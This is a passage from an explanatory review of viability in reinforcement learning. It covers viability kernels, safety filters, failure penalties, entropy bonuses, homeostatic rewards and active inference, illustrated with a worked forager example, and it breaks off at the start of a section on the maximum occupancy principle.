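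Requiring certainty also means that even a small chance of failure can shrink or empty the kernel. Suppose the forager slips into Sliding on 1% of its retreats. No action at Edge is then certain to stay safe, so the algorithm removes Edge, and with it the pair (Safe, work). The forager may only rest. If a falling rock could also kill it at Safe, even with a probability of one in a million per step, the kernel would be empty. The kernel is also empty for the walkers of Byl and Tedrake, which are certain to fall eventually on rough ground.

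*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the kernel by assuming that an adversary chooses the worst possible disturbance at every step. With finitely many states, this gives the same kernel as requiring the agent to stay safe with probability one, because any possible path to failure has a positive probability.

A weaker requirement avoids the empty kernel. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that a policy preserve viability with probability 1 − δ over a horizon of T steps. With δ = 0.05 and T = 10, the slipping forager can work and retreat five times, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. If T is 100, it can still make only five trips and must rest for the other ninety steps. As with health, the designer has to choose the horizon, and the choice changes what the agent may do.

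### Pursuing a task inside the kernel

Heim and Spröwitz emphasise that the viable pairs depend only on the dynamics and the failure set. A designer can therefore compute them before deciding what the agent is for. A policy that uses only viable pairs will never fail, but one that starts in the kernel and sometimes uses a non-viable pair risks failure.

The forager's best permitted policy is to work and retreat, which yields a return of 5.26 from Safe. Without the constraint it could get 10, so guaranteeing survival reduces its return by nearly half. An agent can pursue any task while staying inside the kernel, but it may not be able to complete it. The forager, for example, would fail if its task were to collect the 10.

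A safety filter can enforce the constraint by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing it if it would take the agent out of the kernel. A perfect filter replaces only those actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. If the forager proposes to grab, the filter makes it retreat, and the forager receives the reward for retreating. An ordinary learning algorithm can train in this filtered environment without any information about the cliff. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The same filter can be used for any task with the same dynamics and failure set.

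This answers a common worry that filtering actions during training limits what the agent eventually learns. But the theorem assumes a perfect filter, unchanging dynamics and episodes that always begin inside the kernel.

Oh and colleagues tested imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car must drive to a goal inside a walled square without hitting any of the four pillars. In the other, it must drive round a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered methods, one that ends the episode at each violation and one that limits the average cost of violations.

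A filter that simulated the car's future motion to check that it could still stop safely allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Final performance under both filters matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. The first filter prevented all violations partly because a stopped car can always stay safe by standing still, an option that an aircraft in flight does not have.

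Rao and colleagues object to filters for a different reason. If the task policy ignores safety, it may keep pushing against the boundary of the kernel, and the filter's repeated corrections make the motion erratic. The forager shows how this can happen even after training with a filter. With the filter in place, proposing to grab has the same effect as proposing to retreat, so the forager has no incentive to stop proposing the grab. Rao and colleagues instead learn a single value function in which the estimated safety of the policy caps the value of the task. Their experiments produced near-zero violations, but did not eliminate them.

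Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser constraint, which limits the expected total cost of failures. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy this constraint and still fail catastrophically on rare occasions. For example, the limit might permit a policy that kills the forager in one run out of a thousand.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

A filter requires at least an approximation of the viability kernel. A simpler and very common practice is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails, then run an ordinary learning algorithm. Engineers long chose the size of this penalty by trial and error. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty is enough for a broad class of problems.

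The forager needs only a short calculation. Let it pay a penalty p on entering Dead. Grabbing from Edge now earns 10 at once and costs p one step later, so it is worth 10 − 0.9p. Working and retreating for ever is worth 4.74 from Edge, whatever the penalty, because a forager that does so never pays it. Retreating is at least as good if

10 − 0.9p ≤ 4.74

which means that p must be at least about 5.85. Above that value, every optimal policy is safe. It is also the best of the safe policies, because the penalty has no effect on the ranking of policies that never fail.

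The general proof uses the same asymmetry. For each state in the kernel, some policy never incurs the penalty, so the state's value has a lower bound that does not depend on p. Every policy eventually incurs the penalty from an unviable state, so that state's value falls without limit as p rises. Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit on how long the agent can postpone failure after leaving the kernel. Without that limit, discounting could shrink the penalty to almost nothing before the agent incurred it. Even with the limit, the required penalty can grow exponentially with the delay.

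Their formula for a sufficient penalty is deliberately cautious. It compares the best immediate reward for leaving the kernel, minus the discounted penalty, with the worst immediate reward for staying plus the discounted lowest value of any state inside. For the forager, 10 − 0.9p must be less than 0 + 0.9 × 4.74, so p must exceed 6.37. The exact threshold is lower because the worst viable reward and the lowest viable value do not occur together.

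The penalty needed depends heavily on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 at the desired orbit, any positive penalty was enough, since a satellite that fails can't collect the reward. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the desired height at any velocity, some of the rewarded states were outside the kernel, and making the value function safe required a penalty of 111. A different reward, which was lower when the satellite moved fast or used its thruster, required a penalty of 136. Rewards like these are common because they give a learning algorithm more guidance than a single distant goal, but they can also make failure attractive.

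With no task reward, any positive penalty works, and the states with value zero are exactly the kernel. For example, if the forager's only reward is −1 for dying, Safe and Edge have value 0 and Sliding has value −1. An ordinary algorithm for estimating values can therefore find the kernel without a separate trimming procedure.

In theory, a penalty of a million is as good as one of 6, but in practice the size of the penalty also affects learning. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties make the estimated gradients noisier and can lead to overly conservative behaviour. Massiani and colleagues also point out that neural networks use the same parameters to estimate the values of many states. A very low value at Sliding can therefore lower the estimate for Edge, although the theorem relies on the two being independent. They leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when values are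 estimated this way.

Large penalties can also be harmful in theory if the world is uncertain. For the forager that slips on 1% of its retreats, the best policy with a penalty between about 6.4 and 123 is to work and retreat, accepting the small risk. Above about 123, the expected penalty for each trip to Edge exceeds the reward, so the forager rests forever. Whether that is the right outcome depends on how much the designer minds losing a forager. The designer can no longer avoid that question by choosing an enormous penalty, as in the deterministic case. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure, and recommend a limit on risk instead.

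However, a penalty is a poor substitute for such a limit. Suppose the designer of the original, deterministic forager would let it grab on one in every hundred visits to Edge. The forager always grabs if the penalty is below 5.85 and never grabs if it is higher. At exactly 5.85, grabbing and retreating are equally good, so every mixture of the two is optimal, including always grabbing. No penalty makes the policy the designer wants the only optimal one. Massiani and colleagues show with a two-state example that this can happen whenever the permitted risk is greater than zero. The difficulty disappears when the permitted risk is zero, because the constrained problem is then an ordinary MDP with the unviable states and actions left out.

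Unlike a strict constraint, penalties still guide the agent outside the kernel, where no policy satisfies the constraint. Discounting makes later penalties smaller, so a penalised agent prefers to fail later, other rewards being equal.

### Counting the actions that remain

The kernel does not distinguish Safe from Edge, though a mistake is fatal at Edge but not at Safe. Heim and colleagues propose distinguishing them by the number of viable actions in each state. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, they use the size of the viable range instead. The measure of an action is the measure of the state it leads to.

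| State | Viable actions | Measure of the state | Measure of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | rest, work | 2 | rest 2, work 1 |
| Edge | retreat | 1 | retreat 2, grab 0 |
| Sliding | none | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | none | 0 | 0 |

Their example is a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. At each step it can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths. At the lowest level above the ground, it has not yet crashed, but even full thrust can't save it. One level higher, only one of the three actions prevents a crash. The ship can hover there forever if it chooses that action at every step, but it can never climb back up.

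Heim and Spröwitz provide some evidence that counting viable actions is useful. They compared their runner's straight springy leg with a jointed leg that has a spring at the knee. The viable states were the same for both, so the kernel alone gives no reason to prefer either leg. But the jointed leg had a 36% larger set of viable state-action pairs. With that leg, some policy could keep the runner going for ever despite errors of up to 20 degrees in its landing angle, compared with 10.75 degrees for the straight leg.

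The measure counts the actions that avoid disaster but ignores how many such actions remain in the states they lead to. Heim and colleagues' definition therefore does not guarantee that an agent can keep the measure above a chosen level indefinitely once it is there, although they write that it can. For example, a state might have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one. An agent that required at least two would accept the first state but could not meet the requirement after its next move.

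Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call the measure myopic for a similar reason. They construct two routes with the same total score, although one gives the agent more chances to avoid a precarious state if its actions are disturbed. The other route matches its score through an extra viable action that leads straight to the precarious state. They propose counting only the options that the policy itself is prepared to use and adding them up over the whole future, which can be done with entropy.

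### Entropy as a margin of safety

Entropy regularisation is a common technique in which the agent receives a bonus for choosing its actions unpredictably. It maximises

expected return + α × expected discounted sum of the entropies of its action choices

The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value, including later bonuses. Most practitioners use the technique because varied actions help an agent explore while it learns. Massiani and colleagues examine how the technique affects the policy after learning ends.

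If a state has n viable actions, a safe policy has an entropy of at most log n there. States beside a danger have fewer viable actions, so they offer a smaller entropy bonus. This makes moving towards the danger less attractive, which also lowers the bonus in nearby states. The effect weakens with distance, and the agent tends to drift away from the boundary of the viability kernel without being explicitly told to keep a margin.

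In the forager example, an entropy bonus adds a margin of safety at the expense of the task. Suppose a filter already rules out the grab. At Safe, the forager can rest or work, so its entropy can reach 0.69, but at Edge it can only retreat, so its entropy is zero. With no entropy bonus, it always works at Safe. It works there 56% of the time with α = 1, 50% with α at about 1.6, and 39% when the bonus completely outweighs the reward.

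Without the filter, a penalty has to deter the forager from grabbing. The earlier theorem no longer holds here, because exp(q/α) is never zero and so the forager always has some chance of grabbing. If α = 1 and entering Dead ends the bonuses, a penalty of 10 leaves a chance of about 1 in 640 on each visit to Edge, and a penalty of 20 reduces it to about 1 in 5 million. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, so none recovers the constrained policy exactly.

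Massiani and colleagues prove two weaker results. They call a policy δ-safe if, in every state of the kernel, it gives each unviable action a probability of at most δ. First, for any δ above zero, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe and brings its action probabilities as close as desired to those of the constrained policy. Second, if δ is small enough, the policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action, never chooses an unviable action, so a finite penalty is enough to make the mode completely safe.

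The difference matters over a long life, because a small δ limits the risk of each decision but doesn't stop the risks from accumulating. With α = 1 and a penalty of 10, a forager that samples its actions from its policy survives for roughly 1,800 steps on average and is certain to die eventually. If it always takes the policy's most probable action instead, it works at Safe, retreats from Edge and never dies.

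The first experiment uses a grid with a cliff in the middle of its bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the right-hand column, losing a point per step. In one version, a fence removes the actions that lead over the edge, so the agent has three actions instead of four in squares beside the cliff. As the temperature rose, the agent's most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer. With no reward except the entropy bonus, an agent starting on the left headed for the top-left corner instead of the goal.

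In the version without a fence, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty, and the policy became less safe. This happened partly because an agent that falls over the cliff in this grid stays there forever but still collects the full entropy bonus for choosing among four actions that have no effect. In the other two experiments, failure ends the episode, which stops the bonus and so acts as an extra penalty.

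The second experiment is a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tips beyond 90 degrees. The reward favours a lean of 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there. All the trained agents leaned towards the target but stopped before the angle beyond which the motor could not prevent failure, and those trained at a higher temperature α stayed closer to upright. Massiani and colleagues then added random disturbances to the actions, which were absent in training. With disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum torque, the mode of the policies avoided failure in 16% of episodes for α = 0.1, 96% for α = 0.2 and 100% for α = 0.5.

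The third experiment uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged jumper, with a penalty of several hundred points for falling. Under disturbances of up to half the maximum action, agents trained at α = 0.1 had a success rate of 31%, compared with 92% for those trained at α = 0.8. The more robust agents hopped more slowly. At high temperatures, agents either still hopped forward or learned to stand still, collecting only the reward for remaining upright.

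Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour. The motionless hopper succeeds by any measure of survival but fails at the task the designer wanted. The forager does the same if it follows the mode of its policy at a temperature above 1.6, resting at Safe forever. In both cases the agent could have done the task safely within the constraint, but the entropy bonus made the task not worth doing.

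These results are good evidence that the method can help an agent withstand disturbed actions, but do not show how far it generalises. The theorems cover the effects of penalties and temperature, but the claim that more entropy means more resistance to disturbance rests on an informal argument and three fairly simple environments. The hopper results also varied widely between training runs, and at α = 1 the average success rate without disturbance was only 89%.

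### Who decides what counts as failure

All these methods take the failure set as given. Heim and colleagues say that the designer can define it arbitrarily. In the examples, the satellite fails if it drifts out of radio range or crashes, and the runner on a springy leg fails if it turns round, even though drifting out of range or turning round doesn't necessarily stop the machine from working.

An error in the failure set therefore carries through to the kernel. If the forager's designer leaves out Dead, the kernel contains all four states and grabbing is allowed. If the designer adds Edge as a precaution, the forager can never work. For the constraint to keep an agent viable in the sense of Christov-Moore and colleagues, the failure set must contain exactly the agent's terminal states.

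A failure state does not have to be absorbing either. The trimming algorithm works the same way whether or not the agent could continue after failing. As Massiani and colleagues note in both *Safe Value Functions* and *Viability of Future Actions*, the penalty theorems also extend to recoverable failures, but the required penalty may be larger.

Suppose somebody rescues the dead forager and puts it back at Safe one step later. A forager that grabs once and then behaves well now gets 10 − 0.9p, plus 3.84 from its life after the rescue. For retreating to be at least as good, p has to be about 10.1 instead of 5.85. The milder failure needs the larger penalty because permanent death already takes away all the forager's future rewards, so the penalty only has to offset what the forager gains from grabbing beyond that loss.

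## Viability as homeostasis

A discounted penalty for failure has little effect on an agent until failure is near. Suppose a robot's battery loses 1% of its charge at every step, and the robot fails when the battery is flat. With a full battery and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalty is 100 steps away and has a weight of about 0.00003. By the time this weight is large enough to change the robot's behavior, the charger may be out of reach. A designer can instead reward the robot for keeping its charge up, since the charge starts falling long before failure. Many causes of death, such as starvation and freezing, are also gradual enough to detect early, unlike a fall from a cliff. Living things respond to these early signs through homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow ranges.

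### From essential variables to a drive

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called these quantities essential variables because an organism survives only while each stays within certain limits. In the 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own settings at random when a variable left its range, until it found settings that kept the variable stable. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, points out that random search kept such machines from scaling up. Yoshida instead uses reinforcement learning and restates the objective as the probability of surviving several steps, which is close to what Christov-Moore and colleagues call health.

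A thermostat uses simple feedback, comparing the temperature with a target and correcting the difference. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin listed three difficulties with explaining animal behaviour this way. Animals eat and drink before their bodies show any deficit. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered straight to the stomach, though both correct the deficit. And a feedback signal can show that an animal needs food without showing how to get it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explains how an agent learns to get rewards but not what makes something rewarding.

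Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine the two by defining reward as a reduction in need, an idea they take from the psychologist Clark Hull. They describe the body's condition as a point H in a homeostatic space, which has one axis for each regulated variable. The set point H* is the ideal condition, and the drive D is the distance from it:

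D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the variables, and m and n are free parameters. When both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome, such as a meal, changes the body's condition by K, its reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For example, an animal that is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water has a drive of 5. Food that supplies 3 units of energy reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. The same food gives a reward of 3 to an animal that is equally hungry but not thirsty, and −3 to one already at its set point. In experiments, too, thirst suppresses animals' responses for food.

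When n is larger than m and both exceed 1, the drive grows faster the further the body is from its set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. Reducing the deviation from 5 to 4 then earns a reward of 9, while reducing it from 2 to 1 earns only 3. This also makes the agent avoid risk. A guaranteed deviation of 2 gives a drive of 4, but an even chance of 0 or 4 gives an average drive of 8. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of energy, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. This preference helps an agent survive if large deviations are what kill it.

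The reward depends on the body's condition, so the MDP's state must include that condition as well as the agent's surroundings. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that this can make learning impractical unless the algorithm exploits the structure of the problem.

### Why drive reduction minimises deviation

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and Dₜ the drive after step t. Step t then earns Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ, with a weight of γ^(t−1). Each later drive appears twice in the total: step t subtracts Dₜ with weight γ^(t−1), and the next step adds it back with the slightly smaller weight γᵗ. The difference between these weights is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). D₀ appears only once, so

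Σ γ^(t−1) (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Dₜ

where both sums start at t = 1 and run for ever, and the drive stays bounded. No policy can change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive. The policy with the largest discounted reward is therefore the one with the smallest discounted sum of deviations. If outcomes are random, the same holds for the expected values.

With γ = 1, this argument fails because 1 − γ is zero and the sum of deviations disappears from the equation. The total reward over any stretch of time is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Suppose an agent starts at a deviation of 3 and can reach the set point either in three steps, through 2 and 1, or in two, by jumping to 9 and then to 0. Without discounting, both routes earn 3. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 2.71 and the detour 2.1, because the penalty for the increase comes first and the later reward for undoing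 it is discounted.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay physiologically stable. A reviewer of the paper objected that the argument treats every path as reversible. An animal whose temperature has reached 45°C cannot return to 37°C, so it does not need discounting to make the round trip unattractive. The reviewer added that the theory explains a problem that arises only in its own formalism. That seems right, because the need for discounting comes from rewarding *changes* in the drive. If the reward were −D instead, the direct route would score −3 and the detour −9 without any discounting. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation of discounting.

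Their own proof covers only paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) restates the result with the same restriction. The infinite sum above does not need this restriction, but neither version covers an agent that dies partway.

### Acting before a deficit appears

Simple feedback corrects a variable only after it has moved, but an agent that learns to maximise drive reduction can act earlier. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment in which rats received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each preceded by a distinctive cue. On the first day the rats' temperature fell significantly, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They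 had evidently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue, before the ethanol could cool them.

In the simulation, an agent observes the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later regardless of the choice. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Warming up early pushes the temperature slightly above the set point, which brings a small penalty, but it prevents a larger fall later. Across 500 simulated agents, the warming response became more common with training and the average fall in temperature shrank. When the simulation left out the ethanol, the response raised the temperature above the set point, as it had in the rats.

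The simulation shows that rewarding drive reduction is enough to produce anticipation. It is weaker evidence about how rats learn to anticipate, because the agent had only one size of warming response. The agent improved gradually by choosing that response more often, whereas a real animal might also adjust its strength. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* makes this criticism of earlier models and adds that they lack a mechanism for unlearning the response when the ethanol stops. The paper's model adjusts the response from trial to trial and also reproduces the quick return of tolerance when the injections resume.

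Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals can learn to take arbitrary actions before a need arises, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. A theory in which anticipation is only a reflex would not predict this. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues add that the best policy may temporarily make one variable worse to restore another. Their example is fever, in which body temperature leaves its normal range and helps the immune system recover from an infection.

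The rats in the ethanol experiment could learn to anticipate the danger because it was mild enough for them to experience every day. This is harder to learn when the first mistake is fatal.

### Two rewards for an agent that can die

Rewarding −D and rewarding drive reduction favour the same policies for any γ below 1 if the agent can't die. They may favour opposite policies when death is possible, for example when an agent with γ = 0.9 can either live forever at a deviation of 2 or die after three steps.

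If the reward is −D and death is worth zero, every living state has a negative reward unless the body is exactly at its set point, and death ends these losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, living forever at a deviation of 2 scores −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Three steps at that deviation followed by death score −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −5.42, so the agent prefers to die. Even if the deviation on the last step before death is 10, the score is −11.9, which is still higher than −20.

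Under drive reduction, death does not cancel the last deviation. If the process stops after step T, the total subtracts D_T once, with weight γ^(T−1), and never adds any of it back. An agent that stayed at D_T for ever would lose

(1 − γ) (γ^(T−1) + γᵀ + …) D_T = γ^(T−1) D_T

which is the same amount. Drive reduction therefore scores death as if the body remained for ever in the condition in which it died. An agent that starts at a deviation of 2 and stays there earns nothing and loses nothing. One that dies at a deviation of 10 on the third step loses 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, so it prefers to live.

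| Reward | Condition at death | Living for ever at 2 | Dying after three steps | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −D, death worth zero | 2 | −20 | −5.42 | death |
| Drive reduction | 10 | 0 | −6.48 | life |
| Drive reduction | 2 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Drive reduction | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | death |

The last two rows show that the protection depends on the agent dying in a bad condition. An agent that dies suddenly with its variables at 2 does as well as one that stays alive at 2. If it dies at its set point, it does better, because the calculation treats it as satisfied forever.

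The forager is in this position if hunger is the only variable in its drive. The reward then discourages starving but not falling. Suppose the forager starts at Edge with a deviation of 10, and the food it grabs removes all of it. Grabbing the food earns 10 at once. By the equation above, no policy can earn more than D₀, which is also 10, so it is optimal to grab the food and go over the cliff.

One remedy is to include damage among the regulated variables. *EVAAA*, a three-dimensional simulated environment for training homeostatic agents, does this by tracking tissue integrity alongside satiation, hydration and body temperature. If the forager's fall causes a damage deviation of x one step after the grab, grabbing is worth 10 − 0.9x. Staying hungry forever scores zero, so it is better only if x exceeds about 11. The damage deviation acts like the penalty p in the constraint approach, and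 the designer again has to make it large enough.

The difference between the two rewards can also be written as an identity:

Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ = −(1 − γ)Dₜ + (Dₜ₋₁ − γDₜ)

The first term on the right is −D scaled down. The bracketed term is reward shaping, which adds a bonus to help an agent learn. Over a whole life the bonuses sum to D₀ − γᵀD_T, so they depend only on where the agent starts and how its life ends. If the agent never dies, the final term vanishes and the bonuses cannot change the best policy. If it dies, the two rewards differ only by that final term, apart from the scale and the constant D₀.

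Drive reduction also performed best when *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku et al., 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work, using simulated bodies with continuous motor control.

Candia-Rivera proposes combining a reward of the −D type with a task. The agent receives the task reward minus λ times a homeostatic cost, where λ sets how much the body's condition matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that task success may then be unable to compensate for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this, because for any fixed λ a large enough task reward outweighs a given cost. And if death is worth zero, an agent whose combined reward is negative at every step would still get a higher return by dying.

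### Preferences as probabilities

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, replaces the reward with a probability distribution over the states the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make its actual states fit that distribution. A condition H with probability p(H) has surprise −ln p(H), so rarer conditions are more surprising. Keramati and Gutkin show that if the probability of finding an organism in condition H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), where D(H) is the drive, then surprise equals drive plus a constant. Each extra unit of drive then divides a condition's probability by about 2.7.

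An agent choosing a policy has to judge conditions that it has not yet reached. Active inference does this by minimising expected free energy, which for one future step is

G = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s)/P(s)] + Σ Q(s) H(o | s)

Q(s) is the probability of reaching state s under the policy, and P(s) is the preferred probability of that state. The first sum, often called risk, measures how far the predicted states depart from the preferred ones. H(o | s) is the entropy of the observations the agent would receive in state s. The second sum, called ambiguity, is therefore high when the agent expects observations that reveal little about its state.

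Suppose a robot prefers to be cool with probability 0.9 and hot with probability 0.1. A policy that makes the two equally likely has a risk of 0.51. A policy that always keeps the robot cool has a risk of 0.11, while one that lets it become hot 10% of the time has a risk of zero. The risk term rewards matching the preferred distribution, so an agent with these preferences would rather be hot occasionally than never. To make the agent strictly avoid being hot, the designer has to give that state a preferred probability close to zero. Likewise, how strongly active inference penalizes death depends on how low the preferred probability of being dead is.

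Ambiguity can also override regulation. If the policy that keeps the robot cool takes it somewhere its thermometer gives one of two readings at random, the ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.69, and G rises to 0.80. The policy with an even chance of overheating has a G of only 0.51 if the thermometer works perfectly there. The robot would choose the more dangerous place because it could measure its temperature there. Reliable sensors help an agent survive in the long run, but over a single step they don't justify the higher risk of overheating.

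A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, who claimed authorship of the free energy principle behind active inference, found the application of optimal control to homeostasis "a little self-evident". The reviewer also argued that free parameters such as m, n and γ weaken the claim to derive the best behaviour from first principles. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two theories operate at different levels. Theirs specifies a reward that standard learning algorithms can use, while the free-energy account does not need a separate concept of reward. With either theory, a designer still has to decide how to set the agent's targets, which are set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory and preferred probabilities in the free-energy account.

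### Homeostatic agents in simulation and in robots

Early studies used small simulated worlds with a few actions. According to the 2025 review, researchers have since combined homeostatic rewards with deep neural networks, so agents can learn from camera images and control many joints at once. Simulated animals have learned to walk without a reward for walking, because they had to move to reach food. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) extends the framework from discrete steps to continuous time, and other work has tested it on a physical robot.

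An agent with several needs has a harder time balancing exploration against using what it already knows. If it has found water but not food, it has to keep returning to the water while it searches for food. Yoshida and colleagues highlight work that gives each need its own sub-agent and has the sub-agents compete to choose the next action. This approach seems to improve efficiency in complex environments. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers minimised homeostatic errors plus a penalty for moving, and they began to plan when resources were sparse.

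The review also describes an option between learning everything from experience and knowing the whole environment in advance. An agent may know how its own variables change, just as people can predict when they will be hungry, without knowing where the food is. This would suit robots well, since an engineer can usually measure how fast a battery drains but cannot list every place the robot will go.

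These results show that homeostatic rewards can produce complex behaviour without a reward designed for each task. They are weaker evidence that such agents are more viable than others. Testing that would require comparing how long the agents survive, including in environments where they can die while their internal variables are still within normal ranges.

### Set points and survival boundaries

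A set point is the value at which the agent tries to keep a variable, and a survival boundary is the value beyond which the agent dies. The drive measures distance from the set point, and it reflects how close the agent is to death only if it has the right shape. Suppose a body has a set point of 37°C and dies above 45°C or below 25°C. Keramati and Gutkin's symmetric drive is the same at 44°C and 30°C, although 44°C is one degree from death and 30°C is five. Candia-Rivera allows for such cases by letting the penalty rise at different rates above and below a variable's preferred range.

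In principle, the drive could be defined directly from the probability of survival, as D(H) = −ln s(H), where s(H) is the probability of surviving one step in condition H. The sum of the drives along a path is then the negative logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole path. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 on two successive steps, the drives are 0.105 and 0.223, and their sum is −ln 0.72. For a known path, minimising the undiscounted sum of drives is the same as maximising the probability of survival. If the path is random, an agent that minimises the expected sum is more cautious than one that maximises the probability of survival directly, because the logarithm gives extra weight to the paths the agent is least likely to survive.

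With this drive, the set point is the condition in which survival is most likely. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) defines it the same way. Finding s(H) is difficult. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the shape of the drive and the location of the set point in animals. For a new robot, someone has to estimate both, and the tests may destroy a few robots.

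The boundary an agent has to stay within may also lie well inside the lethal limit. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a study of simulated agents, vulnerability means that a deviation reduces the agent's ability to correct it. For example, if a robot's motors weaken as its battery runs down, it might be unable to reach the charger once the charge falls below 15%. At 10%, the robot is still running but is already outside the viability kernel. A drive based only on the chance of surviving the next step would barely change between 16% and 14%, so the agent has to look further ahead to learn that the difference matters.

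Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating shows how a misplaced set point changes behaviour. The model adds a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's condition. If the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point and each portion supplies K units, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With T = 4 and K = 2, the animal behaves as if its set point were one unit higher. In the simulation, agents that started hungry settled at the set point with normal food but above it with tasty food.

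Whether such a shift is dangerous depends on the distance to the lethal limit. A shift of one unit does little harm if the limit is twenty units away. If the limit lies between the true set point and the shifted one, the agent dies because it regulates itself well, whereas a less accurate agent might stop before reaching it.

The same shift in behaviour would follow if the agent underestimated its internal state by T/(2K) units. A robot that overcharges its battery could have a set point that is too high or a sensor that reads too low, and an engineer could not tell from its behaviour alone which one to repair. A system can also fail when every set point is correct. In *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, several variables shared the same control signals. When the model gave some variables much higher priority than others, a deviation in one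 spread to the rest, and the whole system failed to recover.

An agent can also be wrong about what an outcome will do to its body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate the effect of food before digesting it, which would explain why rats do not work for milk delivered to the stomach. They note that reward and stability coincide only if these estimates are right on average. Sodium-deprived rats cannot at first distinguish sodium chloride from lithium chloride by taste and drink both equally readily. Duriez and colleagues reproduced this with simulated rats whose set point for sodium was correct. They chose each salt about 40% of the time, although lithium chloride contains no sodium.

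## Viability as a by-product of keeping options open

A constrained agent needs a failure set and a homeostatic agent needs set points, so a designer has to work out in advance what staying alive requires. A third approach leaves survival out of the objective. The agent tries to keep many futures open, and since a dead agent has only one future, it has a reason to avoid dying. Food matters to such an agent only because eating lets it keep doing other things.

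*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes MOP as reversing the usual view that curiosity evolved because it helps animals find rewards. In MOP, rewards are useful because they let the agent keep exploring. An older proposal, empowerment, has the agent seek states in which its actions have the most influence on what happens next. Both objectives discourage dying, but neither measures survival, and an agent can score well on either without being as safe as it could be.

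### The entropy of future paths

MOP scores a path, meaning a sequence of actions and the states that follow them, by how improbable it was. With state entropy left out, an action that the agent takes a quarter of the time earns ln 4, or 1.39, and an action that it always takes earns nothing. The average of these scores in a given state is the entropy of the agent's policy there. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of such entropies over the whole future:

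V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

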